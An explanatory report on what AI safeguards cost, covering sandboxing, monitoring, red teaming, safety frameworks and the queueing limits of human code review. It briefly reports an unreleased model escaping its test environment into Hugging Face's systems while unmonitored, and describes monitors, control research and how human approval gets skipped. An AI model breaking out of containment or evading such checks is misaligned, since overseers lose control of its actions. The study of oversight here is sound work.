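# AI safeguards and development speed: what safety checks cost and whether competition erodes them

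## What the safeguards are and where they take time

A safeguard is any check or limit meant to keep an AI system from causing harm, during development or use. Some safeguards are people, such as an engineer who reads code before it takes effect. Others are programs, sealed-off computers or written rules about when to stop. All of them use resources that a developer could have put into building a stronger model. Two claims about this trade-off recur in debates over AI policy: that safeguards, above all human review, limit how fast AI can develop, and that competition leads developers to cut safeguards.

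The most relevant companies here are the frontier developers, which build the most capable AI models of their time. At the end of 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from three American companies: Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini, made by its Google DeepMind laboratory). Meta competes with them but is behind. The leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, are some months behind and let anyone download many of their models. Competition from close rivals at home may therefore affect an American developer's safeguards differently from competition with Chinese developers.

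### One model, from training to release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides work on a model into three stages: research, internal deployment (use by the company's own staff) and external deployment (release to the public). Before a model moves to the next stage, it must pass a safety review that covers both the model and the safeguards, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026).

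In the research stage, the developer trains and tests the model. Part of the training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks many times and the training process strengthens the behavior that earned high scores. All of this takes compute, the chips and running time used to train, test and run models. OpenAI holds that alignment, the work of making a model behave as its developers intend, cannot yet prevent harm on its own at this stage, so the company relies on isolation. It runs the model in a sandbox, which limits the files, tools and networks the model can reach, and puts the sandbox inside a separate virtual computer. It also cuts the whole cluster of machines off from the internet. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reported the move to offline training in October, after a series of incidents.

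Because isolation can fail, OpenAI also uses monitoring, which automatically inspects what a model does while it runs and alerts people. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, that it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more expensive automated investigators, which examine the full sequence of activity. The most serious alerts page staff. Staff could hardly do the initial screening themselves, given how much activity there can be. For example, 日本時事新聞 mentions a project in which OpenAI set 10,000 agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, to work on a single mathematical problem.

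In red teaming, testers deliberately try to make a model behave dangerously so that the developer can find faults before release. During research, OpenAI uses it to test the models' isolation by having teams of its own strongest models try to reach the internet. Before release, OpenAI uses it to test the model's behaviour. Some of this testing is automated, but OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also counts red teaming by human experts as evidence when the company decides whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. More chips will speed up the automated attacks but will do little to speed up the experts' work.

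In human review, a person reads and approves an AI system's work, such as a code change, before it takes effect. This can happen at any stage, because the training programs, the tests and many of the safeguards are themselves code. Anthropic, where Claude now writes most of the code, reports in *When AI builds itself* that human review has become "a new bottleneck", the slowest stage of a process, which limits how much work the whole process can complete. Anthropic also uses an automated reviewer to look for bugs and security flaws in proposed changes.

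It is less clear how much protection human approval gives. In 2024 an international group of scientists called for a rule that no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, pointed out that the criteria for meaningful approval remained unclear. An engineer could spend ten seconds or an afternoon reviewing a change before approving it.

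Next, the company's own staff start to use the model for real work. At OpenAI, this gives the model access to the internet, internal messages, the company's source code and parts of its infrastructure. Before this step, OpenAI tests the model's alignment, partly by replaying records of earlier coding sessions, and tests how easily monitors can follow what it is doing. These tests miss some faults. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an OpenAI model whose faults came to light only during limited internal use. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access. A model can therefore repeat part of the cycle, and each repeat adds time that a schedule of planned tests would not show.

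Outsiders have seen little of this stage. Clymer and colleagues noted in April 2025 that the American and British government institutes assessed models only before external release. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* recommends that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use rather than after.

Before releasing a model externally, OpenAI runs further safety tests and publishes the results. It also brings in outside testers for its most capable models. In November 2026, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would examine OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Monitoring continues after release, when automated agents and human investigators look for misuse across many accounts.

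Safety research is not a separate stage of development, but it can affect speed because it uses staff and compute that could go to other work. It includes control research, which looks for ways to prevent harm from AI systems even if those systems do not share their developers' aims.

A developer can also hold a model back at any stage. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had "critical" cyber capabilities, and that it would slow work on the model until the right safeguards were in place (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Pacing means deliberately developing more slowly than one could so that safety work can keep up. Decisions about whether to proceed have been moving earlier in development. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, OpenAI argued that developers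 should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, well before there is a product to release.

### Company safety frameworks

Companies are supposed to make these decisions by rules they wrote beforehand. A company safety framework names dangerous abilities, sets thresholds for them and commits the company to particular safeguards at each threshold. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* also includes readiness to pause development or deployment if those safeguards are missing. By 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon had published policies of this type.

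Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. If a model reaches "Critical", safeguards must be in place during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove leadership's power to override the group.

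These documents are no longer purely voluntary. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet requirements in Californian and European law, while its *Preparedness Framework* includes practices that go beyond what those laws require. A framework may contain a competitor clause, which lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival does not match them.

### Four forms of safety cost

A safety cost is what a safeguard takes away from development. It can take staff hours, calendar days, compute or model ability.

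Safeguards take staff time, even when an alarm is false. When OpenAI's monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If one person from each team spends the full half hour on a false alarm, it takes an hour and a half of staff time.

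Calendar days measure how long a safeguard delays development, regardless of how many people are working. For example, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks in the summer of 2026.

OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses roughly 20% of the inference compute that it covers. Inference means running a model rather than training it.

Lost ability is whatever a safeguard prevents a system from doing, or from doing well. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the example of a self-driving car whose speed is limited. A language model developer can filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it, but the filter may also remove some harmless knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists such filtering among common mitigations.

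These costs are hard to convert into one another. OpenAI's 20% estimate is a share of the inference under monitoring, not of all the company's compute, and OpenAI adds that the cost varies substantially between workloads. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes the 20% more broadly, as "a fifth of the machine, spent watching the machine". If monitored inference takes 30 of every 100 units of a developer's compute, monitoring takes another 6. Using those 6 units for monitoring may delay the next model's release if they would otherwise have gone into training it, but not if the project was waiting for people to read test results.

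Staff hours spent on safety checks cause delays only at a bottleneck. Ten reviewers working in parallel may spend a hundred hours without delaying anything, while a two-hour check can hold up a launch overnight if the only specialist who can do it has gone home. A two-week pause takes two weeks of calendar time but leaves staff and chips free for other work. OpenAI used its pause to harden and red-team its research environments.

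Compute can sometimes replace staff time. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open safety research problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap between the known floor and ceiling on performance. The agents recovered 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. But people still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The amount of compute that replaced staff time in that project would be a poor guide to the cost of automating code review or the judgement that a model is safe to release.

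### Two claims, and what would count as evidence

Askell and colleagues, all then at OpenAI, set out an early version of both claims. Responsible development takes more time and money than incautious development if the resources spent on safety could have produced a less constrained system sooner. Competition makes that delay more damaging to a company, because the first to develop a technology may win customers and secure scarce data and talent. Each company therefore has reason to invest less in safety than it would without rivals, even if all of them would prefer lower risks. The result is a race to the bottom, in which companies cut safeguards to keep up with each other and all end up with fewer than they would choose together.

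The argument depends on there being an advantage to being first. Companies that enter a market late can benefit from the leader's research and face fewer unknowns about customers and regulation, and Askell and colleagues accepted that AI might be such a market. Speed would then matter less, and companies would be under less pressure to compromise on safety. Liability law, regulation and fear of reputational damage also push companies towards caution, although they work less well when customers cannot judge how safe a system is. The paper analyses pessimistic scenarios but does not predict that they will happen.

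Whether safeguards slow development and whether competition erodes them are questions that need separate tests, because developers can keep a safeguard that takes a lot of time and drop one that takes little. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it kept tightening them. By contrast, a developer might stop publishing a test report that takes two people a week to write because no rival publishes one.

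To show that competition eroded a safeguard, the evidence has to establish that the safeguard was reduced, that pressure from a rival caused the reduction, and that other explanations fail. Even the reduction can be hard to establish. After restoring access to its long-running model, OpenAI tuned the monitoring to cut unnecessary interruptions, and says this did not weaken the safeguards. Someone who counted only the interruptions would conclude that the safeguard had weakened. Someone who looked only at the rules could miss a reduction. If a developer spends the same number of days on testing while its models become far more capable, the check may have weakened even though no rule changed.

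It is easier to claim that a rival puts pressure on a company than to show that the pressure changed a particular decision. A record showing that a company shortened a test because a competitor was about to launch would be strong evidence, and so would the use of a competitor clause. Anthropic writes that, without global coordination, companies and governments will have to make difficult safety decisions "under competitive and geopolitical pressures". It is useful to have a developer admit that the pressure exists, but Anthropic doesn't identify any safeguard that anyone cut. Clymer and colleagues warn that market pressure may drive companies to hand most of their software research to AI agents, and so reduce human oversight, but this is a forecast.

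There are usually other possible explanations. A company may drop a check because it did not work, because a program now does it better, because the law changed or because money ran short. It may also misjudge the danger. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI's monitoring was not running on it. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. Haste may have contributed to the misjudgement, but that would need separate evidence.

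This strict standard will miss some real cases. If a company never adopts a safeguard because its rivals have none, there is no reduction to find. Companies also have little reason to publish internal decisions that would embarrass them. A short list of proven cases would therefore be only weak evidence that erosion is rare.

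## The arithmetic of a review bottleneck

Human review limits throughput, the amount of work a process completes per day, because a person can read only so many changes in a day. That number stays roughly the same when AI systems write changes faster. Amdahl's law describes how this affects the time needed for a single change, and queueing theory describes what happens when many changes wait for the same reviewers.

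### Amdahl's law

The computer architect Gene Amdahl made his argument in 1967, about how much faster a computer could run a program if it had more processors. It applies to any job in which only one part gets faster:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that gets faster, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. The remaining share, 1 − p, takes as long as before.

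Suppose an engineer takes 8 hours to write a change and a colleague takes 2 hours to review it. Writing is 8 of the 10 hours, so p is 0.8. If AI makes writing 8 times faster, it takes 1 hour, and the total falls from 10 hours to 3, a speedup of 3.3. Even if writing took no time, the review would still take 2 hours, so the speedup can never exceed 5.

Review now takes two thirds of the total time, up from a fifth. Doubling the speed of writing again would save half an hour, while halving the review time would save an hour.

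For software as a whole, p may be far below 0.8. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) puts writing and testing code at roughly 25–35% of the work of producing software. At 30%, the speedup cannot exceed 1.43. Abolishing review would still leave most of the other 70%, which includes meetings, debugging, documentation and working out what the software should do.

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, applies similar reasoning to human effort. Liang's model splits a task into many small decisions. People specify some of them, check the results and correct errors, which the model assumes takes time in proportion to the size of the task. A better AI agent lowers the human effort per decision (from 0.84 to 0.36 units in one pair of simulations), but a task twice as large still takes twice the effort. Liang acknowledges that this scaling follows almost directly from the assumptions.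 Those assumptions fail where a machine can do the checking, as with a formal mathematical proof, because human checking time then need not grow with the output.

Amdahl's law also assumes a fixed amount of work, done one step after another. In practice, the engineer starts the next change while the colleague is still reading the last one. Before AI, this pair could finish one change every 8 hours, and the reviewer was free for 6 of those hours. With AI, the engineer writes a change every hour, but the reviewer can review only one every 2 hours. Their throughput therefore rises only fourfold, and the pile of unread changes grows by one every 2 hours.

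### Review as a queue

In the simplest queueing model, changes arrive at random and a single reviewer takes them in order, spending a varying amount of time on each. If capacity and arrivals are both counted in changes per day, the average number of days from a change's arrival to the end of its review is:

average time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

With capacity for 100 changes a day, this gives:

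| Arrivals per day | Average time | Average number of changes waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.05 days | 4 |
| 95 | 0.2 days | 19 |
| 99 | 1 day | 99 |
| More than 100 | No stable average | Grows without limit |

How long a change takes to clear review depends on the reviewers' spare capacity, because arrivals are uneven and reviewers need room to catch up after a busy spell. Going from 80 arrivals a day to 99 adds less than a quarter to the workload, but it cuts spare capacity from 20 changes a day to 1, so the average time rises twentyfold. At 110 arrivals a day, the backlog grows by 10 changes a day and would reach 200, or two full days of review, after 20 working days.

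A team of twenty people who each review five changes a day has the same capacity as one reviewer who handles 100 a day, but each review takes a fifth of a day even when there is no queue. Delays still rise steeply as the team nears capacity.

In *How AI Changes DevOps Performance*, Alenezi (2026) simulated a team of eight developers and two reviewers. When AI wrote three quarters of the changes, the median time from first saved code to deployment rose by about 10%. When AI wrote all of them, the reviewers ran out of spare capacity and the average wait for review rose from 2.8 hours to 72. A team with four reviewers, smaller changes and better tests released changes 13% faster when AI wrote three quarters of them. Alenezi had to assume many of the inputs, such as a 40% cut in writing time, so the steepness of the rise is more informative than the exact hours.

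Variation in review time also lengthens queues. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a team that checks AI drafts and later repairs the errors it missed. In the paper's example, a task takes an hour by hand. Checking an AI draft takes half an hour, but 15% of the drafts come back for repair, which raises the average time per task to 0.85 hours. If one task arrives every two hours, the model gives an average wait of 42 minutes with AI and 33 minutes by hand, because an occasional long repair delays every task behind it. AI shortens the wait only when more than about 0.76 tasks arrive per hour, a rate at which a team working by hand would be close to overload.

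Reviewers can stop a backlog from growing by reading less, which weakens the safeguard even without pressure from a rival. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, this is a rational response to congestion, since every minute spent on one draft delays all the others. The reviewer skips any draft whose apparent risk of error is below a threshold, and the threshold rises with the queue. In one illustration, the threshold rose from 11% to 33% as risky drafts became more common. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of the same response in a survey of 2,590 developers at a large software company. Of those who answered a question about how often their reviews were less thorough than they wanted, 47% said this happened more often than before AI-assisted coding and 19% said less often.

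### Ways out and their price

A company whose reviewers have 600 hours a day between them can review 1,200 changes a day at half an hour each. If AI systems produce more than that, the company has several options.

A company can add reviewers, and a few more make a large difference when review is close to capacity. In the queue above, where 99 changes arrive each day, raising capacity from 100 to 110 changes a day cuts the average time a change takes to get through review from a day to about 0.09 days. But ten times as many changes still need ten times as many reviewing hours. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the code in an average change at Meta grew by 106% in a year and the number of changes per developer by 51%. Together, these figures imply about three times as much code to read per developer.

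Review also takes time from the author of each change. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) cites a Google finding that an average change takes about 60 minutes of its author's attention between going out for review and being ready to submit. At that rate, 1,200 changes would take 1,200 hours of authors' time as well as the 600 hours of review. AI could free some of those hours by taking over routine work, as Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, although a company might use them to build stronger models instead.

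Teams can also change the size of each piece of work. Larger changes mean fewer reviews, but reviewers miss more in them. Alenezi's simulation assumes that review time grows more slowly than the length of a change and that the chance of spotting a fault falls as the change gets longer. Under those assumptions, combining four 100-line changes into one 400-line change saves about a third of the review time but halves the chance of catching each fault, from 35% to 17.5%. Smaller, simpler changes are easier to check, but authors must spend time dividing their work, and reviewers may lose sight of how the pieces fit together. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 18% of respondents had used or seen a rule that blocked changes above a certain size or complexity.

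A machine can review the changes first. If it removes simple errors and cuts the human reading time from 30 minutes to 20, the 600 hours cover 1,800 changes. If it instead approves 60% of changes without a person, the same hours cover 3,000. Meta's system approves some changes alone, after applying fixed rules, a risk score and a language-model review. Adams and colleagues report that it reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. Developers later reversed its changes a third as often as other changes, and its changes had one fiftieth the rate of production incidents. But the system selects low-risk changes, which should cause fewer problems whoever reviews them, so these rates do not show that it reviews better than people do.

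Machine review uses compute, and people have to deal with its mistakes. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 28% of respondents who answered the question found AI feedback difficult or slow to verify at least half the time. Developers who used AI for review reported no less trouble keeping up with the volume than those who did not, perhaps because the busiest had the most reason to adopt it. The software consultancy Scott Logic warns that a model may approve flawed code because it has the same blind spots as the model that wrote it. The firm recommends AI review as a filter before human review, never as the final approval.

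The company can also have people review only a sample of changes. If they review one in ten, the same 600 hours allow a throughput of 12,000 changes a day. The share reviewed multiplied by the throughput is always 1,200, so raising one lowers the other. A random sample leaves about 90% of the faulty changes unreviewed. If 1% of the 12,000 changes are faulty, that is about 108 a day, and reviewers may miss some of the other 12.

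A random sample is more useful for measuring quality than for stopping individual faults. Reading 1,200 changes a day would give the company a fairly good estimate of how many of its changes are faulty, provided the reviewers recognise the faults. It would also help engineers find mistakes that a model keeps repeating, though it would miss most one-off faults. If the same mistake appears in 20 changes, there is an 88% chance that the sample includes at least one of them, and engineers can then search for the rest.

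Changes differ in risk, so reviewing the riskiest ones catches more faults than reviewing a random selection. Adams and colleagues give the example of a risk score that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause production incidents. If the score worked equally well on the 120 faulty changes, reviewing the flagged changes would leave 48 faulty ones unreviewed, compared with 108 if reviewers picked 10% at random. This depends on new faults resembling those the score was trained to detect.

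Finally, the company can leave review as it is and accept fewer changes. The essay *The Final Bottleneck* describes this approach in open-source software, where one project, OpenClaw, had more than 2,500 proposed changes open. Another project, Pi, automatically closes proposals from people its maintainers do not already trust. Under this approach, some work never enters the process. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) shows that with fixed reviewing capacity and steadily growing demand, the share of work admitted has to keep falling towards zero. If demand doubled every year, the share would have to halve every year.

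### Rework and other limits on speed

Review can also save time by preventing rework. In the first example, ten reviews take 20 hours. If they prevent one serious fault that would have taken more than 20 hours to repair, they save time overall.

Rework can cancel out the benefit of faster writing. In Bartolucci and Vivo's example, if 30% of AI drafts came back for repair rather than 15%, the average task would take 1.2 hours of human time, more than the hour it takes by hand. Rework can also make a team look more productive than it is. In Alenezi's simulation of a team with two reviewers, deployments rose from 3.6 to 5.2 a week when AI wrote three quarters of the changes, but the whole increase was unplanned repairs, and planned deployments stayed at 2.5.

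How much time review saves depends on how much longer defects take to fix when they are found late. Scott Logic repeats a common belief among software engineers that the cost of fixing a defect rises exponentially the later it is found. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, tested that belief on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 and found that later fixes did not consistently or substantially take more effort. A company therefore cannot assume that review saves more time than it takes, and would have to measure its own repairs to find out. The study predates AI-written code, and it measured effort, which would be a poor measure of how serious a fault is if it let a model escape its sandbox.

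Anthropic reports that review is the bottleneck for code, but code is only one input to a new model. If a laboratory has enough chips to test 50 changes a day and enough reviewers to check 100, dropping review would not raise its throughput. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) lists other possible limits on AI research, including compute for experiments, training data, tasks that are hard to automate and good ideas that become harder to find.

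*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how easily AI developers can substitute research labour for compute, and its two models give opposite answers. In the baseline model, labour can readily make up for a shortage of compute, so faster review could speed up research considerably. In the other model, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, extra labour achieves little without more compute. The answer depends largely on whether small experiments can show what will work at full scale. The paper's data on research compute and wages are also limited.

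Some stages take a long time however many people or AI agents work on them. Chan, Winter and colleagues note that a training run can last three months or more. A two-day review before a three-month run would lengthen the schedule by about 2%, but the same review would double the time needed for a change that took two days to write and test.

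## Workplace records and trials of human review

Frontier developers publish figures on how much code their AI systems write, but hardly any on how long people take to check it. Most of the evidence on review comes from open-source projects and a few trials. It shows that review can be slow, which can hold development back. It also shows that people often skip review and that reviewers miss faults, both of which make it a weaker safeguard.

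### Output at Anthropic and OpenAI

*When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase that May. The share had been in the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic also polled 130 members of its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview, a Claude model, as they would have without any AI.

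Anthropic says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. It also expects the true gain in March was somewhat below fourfold, partly because developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. It adds that the 80% figure may be too low, since its records omit some of Claude's code and the remainder includes code that other programs generated.

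Even a smaller increase would leave reviewers with much more to read. If reviewing an engineer's daily code took a colleague one hour in 2024, reviewing eight times as much at the same speed would take the whole working day. Anthropic's statement that human review has become a bottleneck is consistent with this arithmetic and with Amdahl's law. But the company doesn't report waiting times, the size of the backlog or the number of reviewers, so outsiders cannot tell whether a change typically waits an hour or a week.

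Anthropic tested its automated reviewer on past incidents on claude.ai, its public chat service, and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them. Anthropic's engineers had missed those bugs, so the reviewer finds some faults that people miss. Anthropic does not report how many false alarms it would have raised, and results from a chat service may not hold for training code or a sandbox. *Who Approved This?* (2026) notes that Anthropic's review agents comment on nearly every internal change but do not approve any, which presumably leaves the final decision to a person.

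OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures the load in agent-workdays, each equal to eight hours of an agent's running time. By mid-August, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, it had used fewer agent-workdays than human workdays.

At that ratio, agents do almost 25 hours of work for every eight-hour day a person works. Someone who spent two hours a day checking would have just under five minutes for each hour of agent work. Spending 15 minutes on each of those hours would take more than six hours a day.

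Running time is only a rough guide to how much there is to check. An agent can run for hours and produce a single number, or write a thousand lines in a few minutes. It can also start other agents whose work no person needs to read line by line. Jungco (2026) points out in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* that the ratio does not show that AI provides the equivalent of three additional researchers. The load also varies among researchers. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at OpenAI's public prices, while the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000.

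OpenAI found that people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. This suggests that longer tasks still need a lot of human attention. But an intervention might correct a misunderstanding, supply a missing password or stop something dangerous, and OpenAI does not separate these.

### METR's trials of developers' speed

Developers can badly misjudge how much AI speeds them up. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Between February and June 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI tools.

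On average, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. It increased their time by 19%, but afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%. This error is a good reason to be wary of Anthropic's poll, although it does not show that Anthropic's staff were wrong by as much.

Checking the AI's work explains only part of the slowdown. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. For a task that took 119 minutes with AI and would have taken 100 without it, that would be about 11 minutes of review and cleanup, compared with a 19-minute slowdown.

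Those tools are now far out of date, and METR has found it difficult to repeat the experiment. In February, METR (2026) published results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI cut the time by an estimated 18% for the ten developers returning from the first trial and 4% for the 47 new ones, but neither result was statistically distinguishable from no effect.

METR regards these estimates as unreliable and probably too low. Many developers did not want to do half their work without AI, and those who expected the most from it were the most likely not to take part. Between 30% and 50% of the developers also said they withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI. Others ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

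Both trials measured how long the author worked on a change, but not the reviewer's hours or the days the finished change spent waiting. AI could therefore halve the times METR measured without making a release any earlier.

### How long review takes

Open-source projects offer more direct evidence, because many of them review changes in public on the website GitHub. A developer proposes a change by opening a pull request, and a maintainer, someone responsible for the project, merges or rejects it. By June 2026 AI agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month, according to GitHub figures cited in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026).

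The same paper cites data from Faros AI, a company that sells analysis of developers' work. For each customer, Faros compared the period of lowest AI use with the period of highest use, covering 22,000 developers in all. Median time in review was 441.5% higher when AI use was highest, or more than five times as long. Faros has a commercial interest in companies worrying about review times. Its comparison also cannot separate the effect of AI from anything else that changed between the two periods, such as team size.

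Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, collected the full pull-request histories of 2,860 public projects. They too found that changes were taking longer to merge:

| Median time to merge | May 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-written changes | About 20 minutes | 2–3 hours |
| Human-written changes | About 5 hours | About 8 hours |

Human-written changes would slow down in this way if they were competing with agents' changes for the same reviewers, but the data cannot show that this was the cause. The medians also cover only merged changes, so a project could have thousands of unreviewed proposals and still appear quick.

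Some of the extra time comes from changes going back and forth between author and reviewer. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) cites research in which AI-generated code went through more rounds of review than human-written code.

Reviewers also spend time on changes they reject. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 11,048 agent-written changes in popular projects and found that maintainers had rejected 39%. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) reports a rejection rate of 46% for 3,225 bug fixes by four agents. Both studies use the same dataset, AIDev, so neither independently confirms the other.

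Differences between developers do not seem to fully explain the lower merge rate for changes made with agents. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a comparison in which maintainers merged changes that developers made with Claude Code less often than changes the same developers wrote themselves for the same projects. Not every rejection reflects a careful reading, however. In another study cited there, maintainers closed most of the rejected changes without commenting on the code.

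### How often people skip review

In mid-2025, the projects that Agarwal and colleagues studied merged more than half of agent-written changes without human review. By February 2026 the share had fallen to about 12%, close to the steady 14% for human-written changes. Maintainers seem to have become less willing to accept agents' work without reviewing it.

People were also selective about what they reviewed. In projects that merged some changes without review, they skipped review for 69% of agents' changes to tests but only 25% of agents' bug fixes. This could be sensible if changes to tests carry less risk, but a faulty test can let faults in later changes through, so skipping review may save less effort than it appears to.

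Amplifying's *Coding Agents* gives a much higher figure for May and June 2026, when 44% of merged agent-written changes had no human reviewer. That snapshot covers only 230 changes, and the rates for individual agents vary widely. The result also depends on what counts as a review. Agarwal and colleagues classified changes by who had taken part in the discussion, averaging across projects over the whole period:

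| People who reviewed the change | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the developer running the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

If the agent counts as the author, the developer who ran it is an independent reviewer, and 65.5% of agent-written changes had an independent review, compared with 48% of human-written ones. If the agent counts as a tool, the developer was checking their own work, and the figure for agent-written changes falls to 25.4%. A frontier AI company that requires human approval has to settle the same question, or an engineer could meet the requirement by approving whatever their own agent produced.

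A recorded approval does not always show that a person read the code. *Who Approved This?* describes a financial technology startup where coding agents acted through employees' accounts. The approvals were meant to show that the company followed its own rules, but an employee's name on a change was weak evidence that the employee had looked at it.

Studies of pull requests also miss code reviews that happen elsewhere. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* gives the example of Zed, a software company that turned off pull requests for a tool called Delta. Its developers instead review changes during conversations with coding agents, and by mid-September 2026, 33 people had made 570 changes to Delta this way. Automated review has also overtaken human review in projects that adopt coding agents, according to a finding cited in *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026).

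Coding agents raise a similar problem, because many ask for permission before they run a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. That rate does not by itself prove carelessness, because 97% of the commands may have been safe. Users do think harder about some decisions, rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval.

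How often people turn off permission requests is better evidence of skipping. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point bypassed these requests or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people asked to approve many requests stop paying close attention to them.

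### What reviewers miss

To find out whether people notice a dangerous request, Anthropic commissioned a trial with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the trial was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automated classifier for harmful commands blocked 89% of the same commands.

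The share of dangerous commands that people blocked fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

The trial also gives a rough idea of what a person adds to an automated check. The classifier blocked 937 of the commands, and people blocked only six of those it let through. Using both would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone. In practice, the combination could do better than this, because people who saw only a few doubtful commands might read them more carefully, or worse, because they might trust the classifier and read less.

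Anthropic published these results when it made the classifier the default for most users, so it had an interest in human approval looking weak. The testers also had none of their own code at risk. An engineer protecting a cluster during a training run might be more careful, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. But the gap is very large, and the decline over a session is consistent with approval fatigue.

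Reviewing a code change takes more time and judgement than approving a command. In March, METR (2026) reported a trial in which four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing who or what had written them. The changes were answers to SWE-bench Verified, a standard programming test in which an answer counts as correct if the code passes automated tests. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency among reviewers. Some of the rejected changes had poor style, but others broke other code or failed to fix the original problem.

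On this evidence, a developer relying on automated tests alone would have accepted many changes that a maintainer would send back. But the newest model in the trial was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and unlike a human author, the AI had no chance to revise its work after comments.

METR measured the inconsistency by giving the same maintainers 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged. The maintainers approved only 68% of the changes. They lacked some of their usual automated tests, and most of the changes they refused were close to acceptable. Still, if reviewers reject about a third of the code that an earlier review accepted, one person's approval is an unreliable measure of quality.

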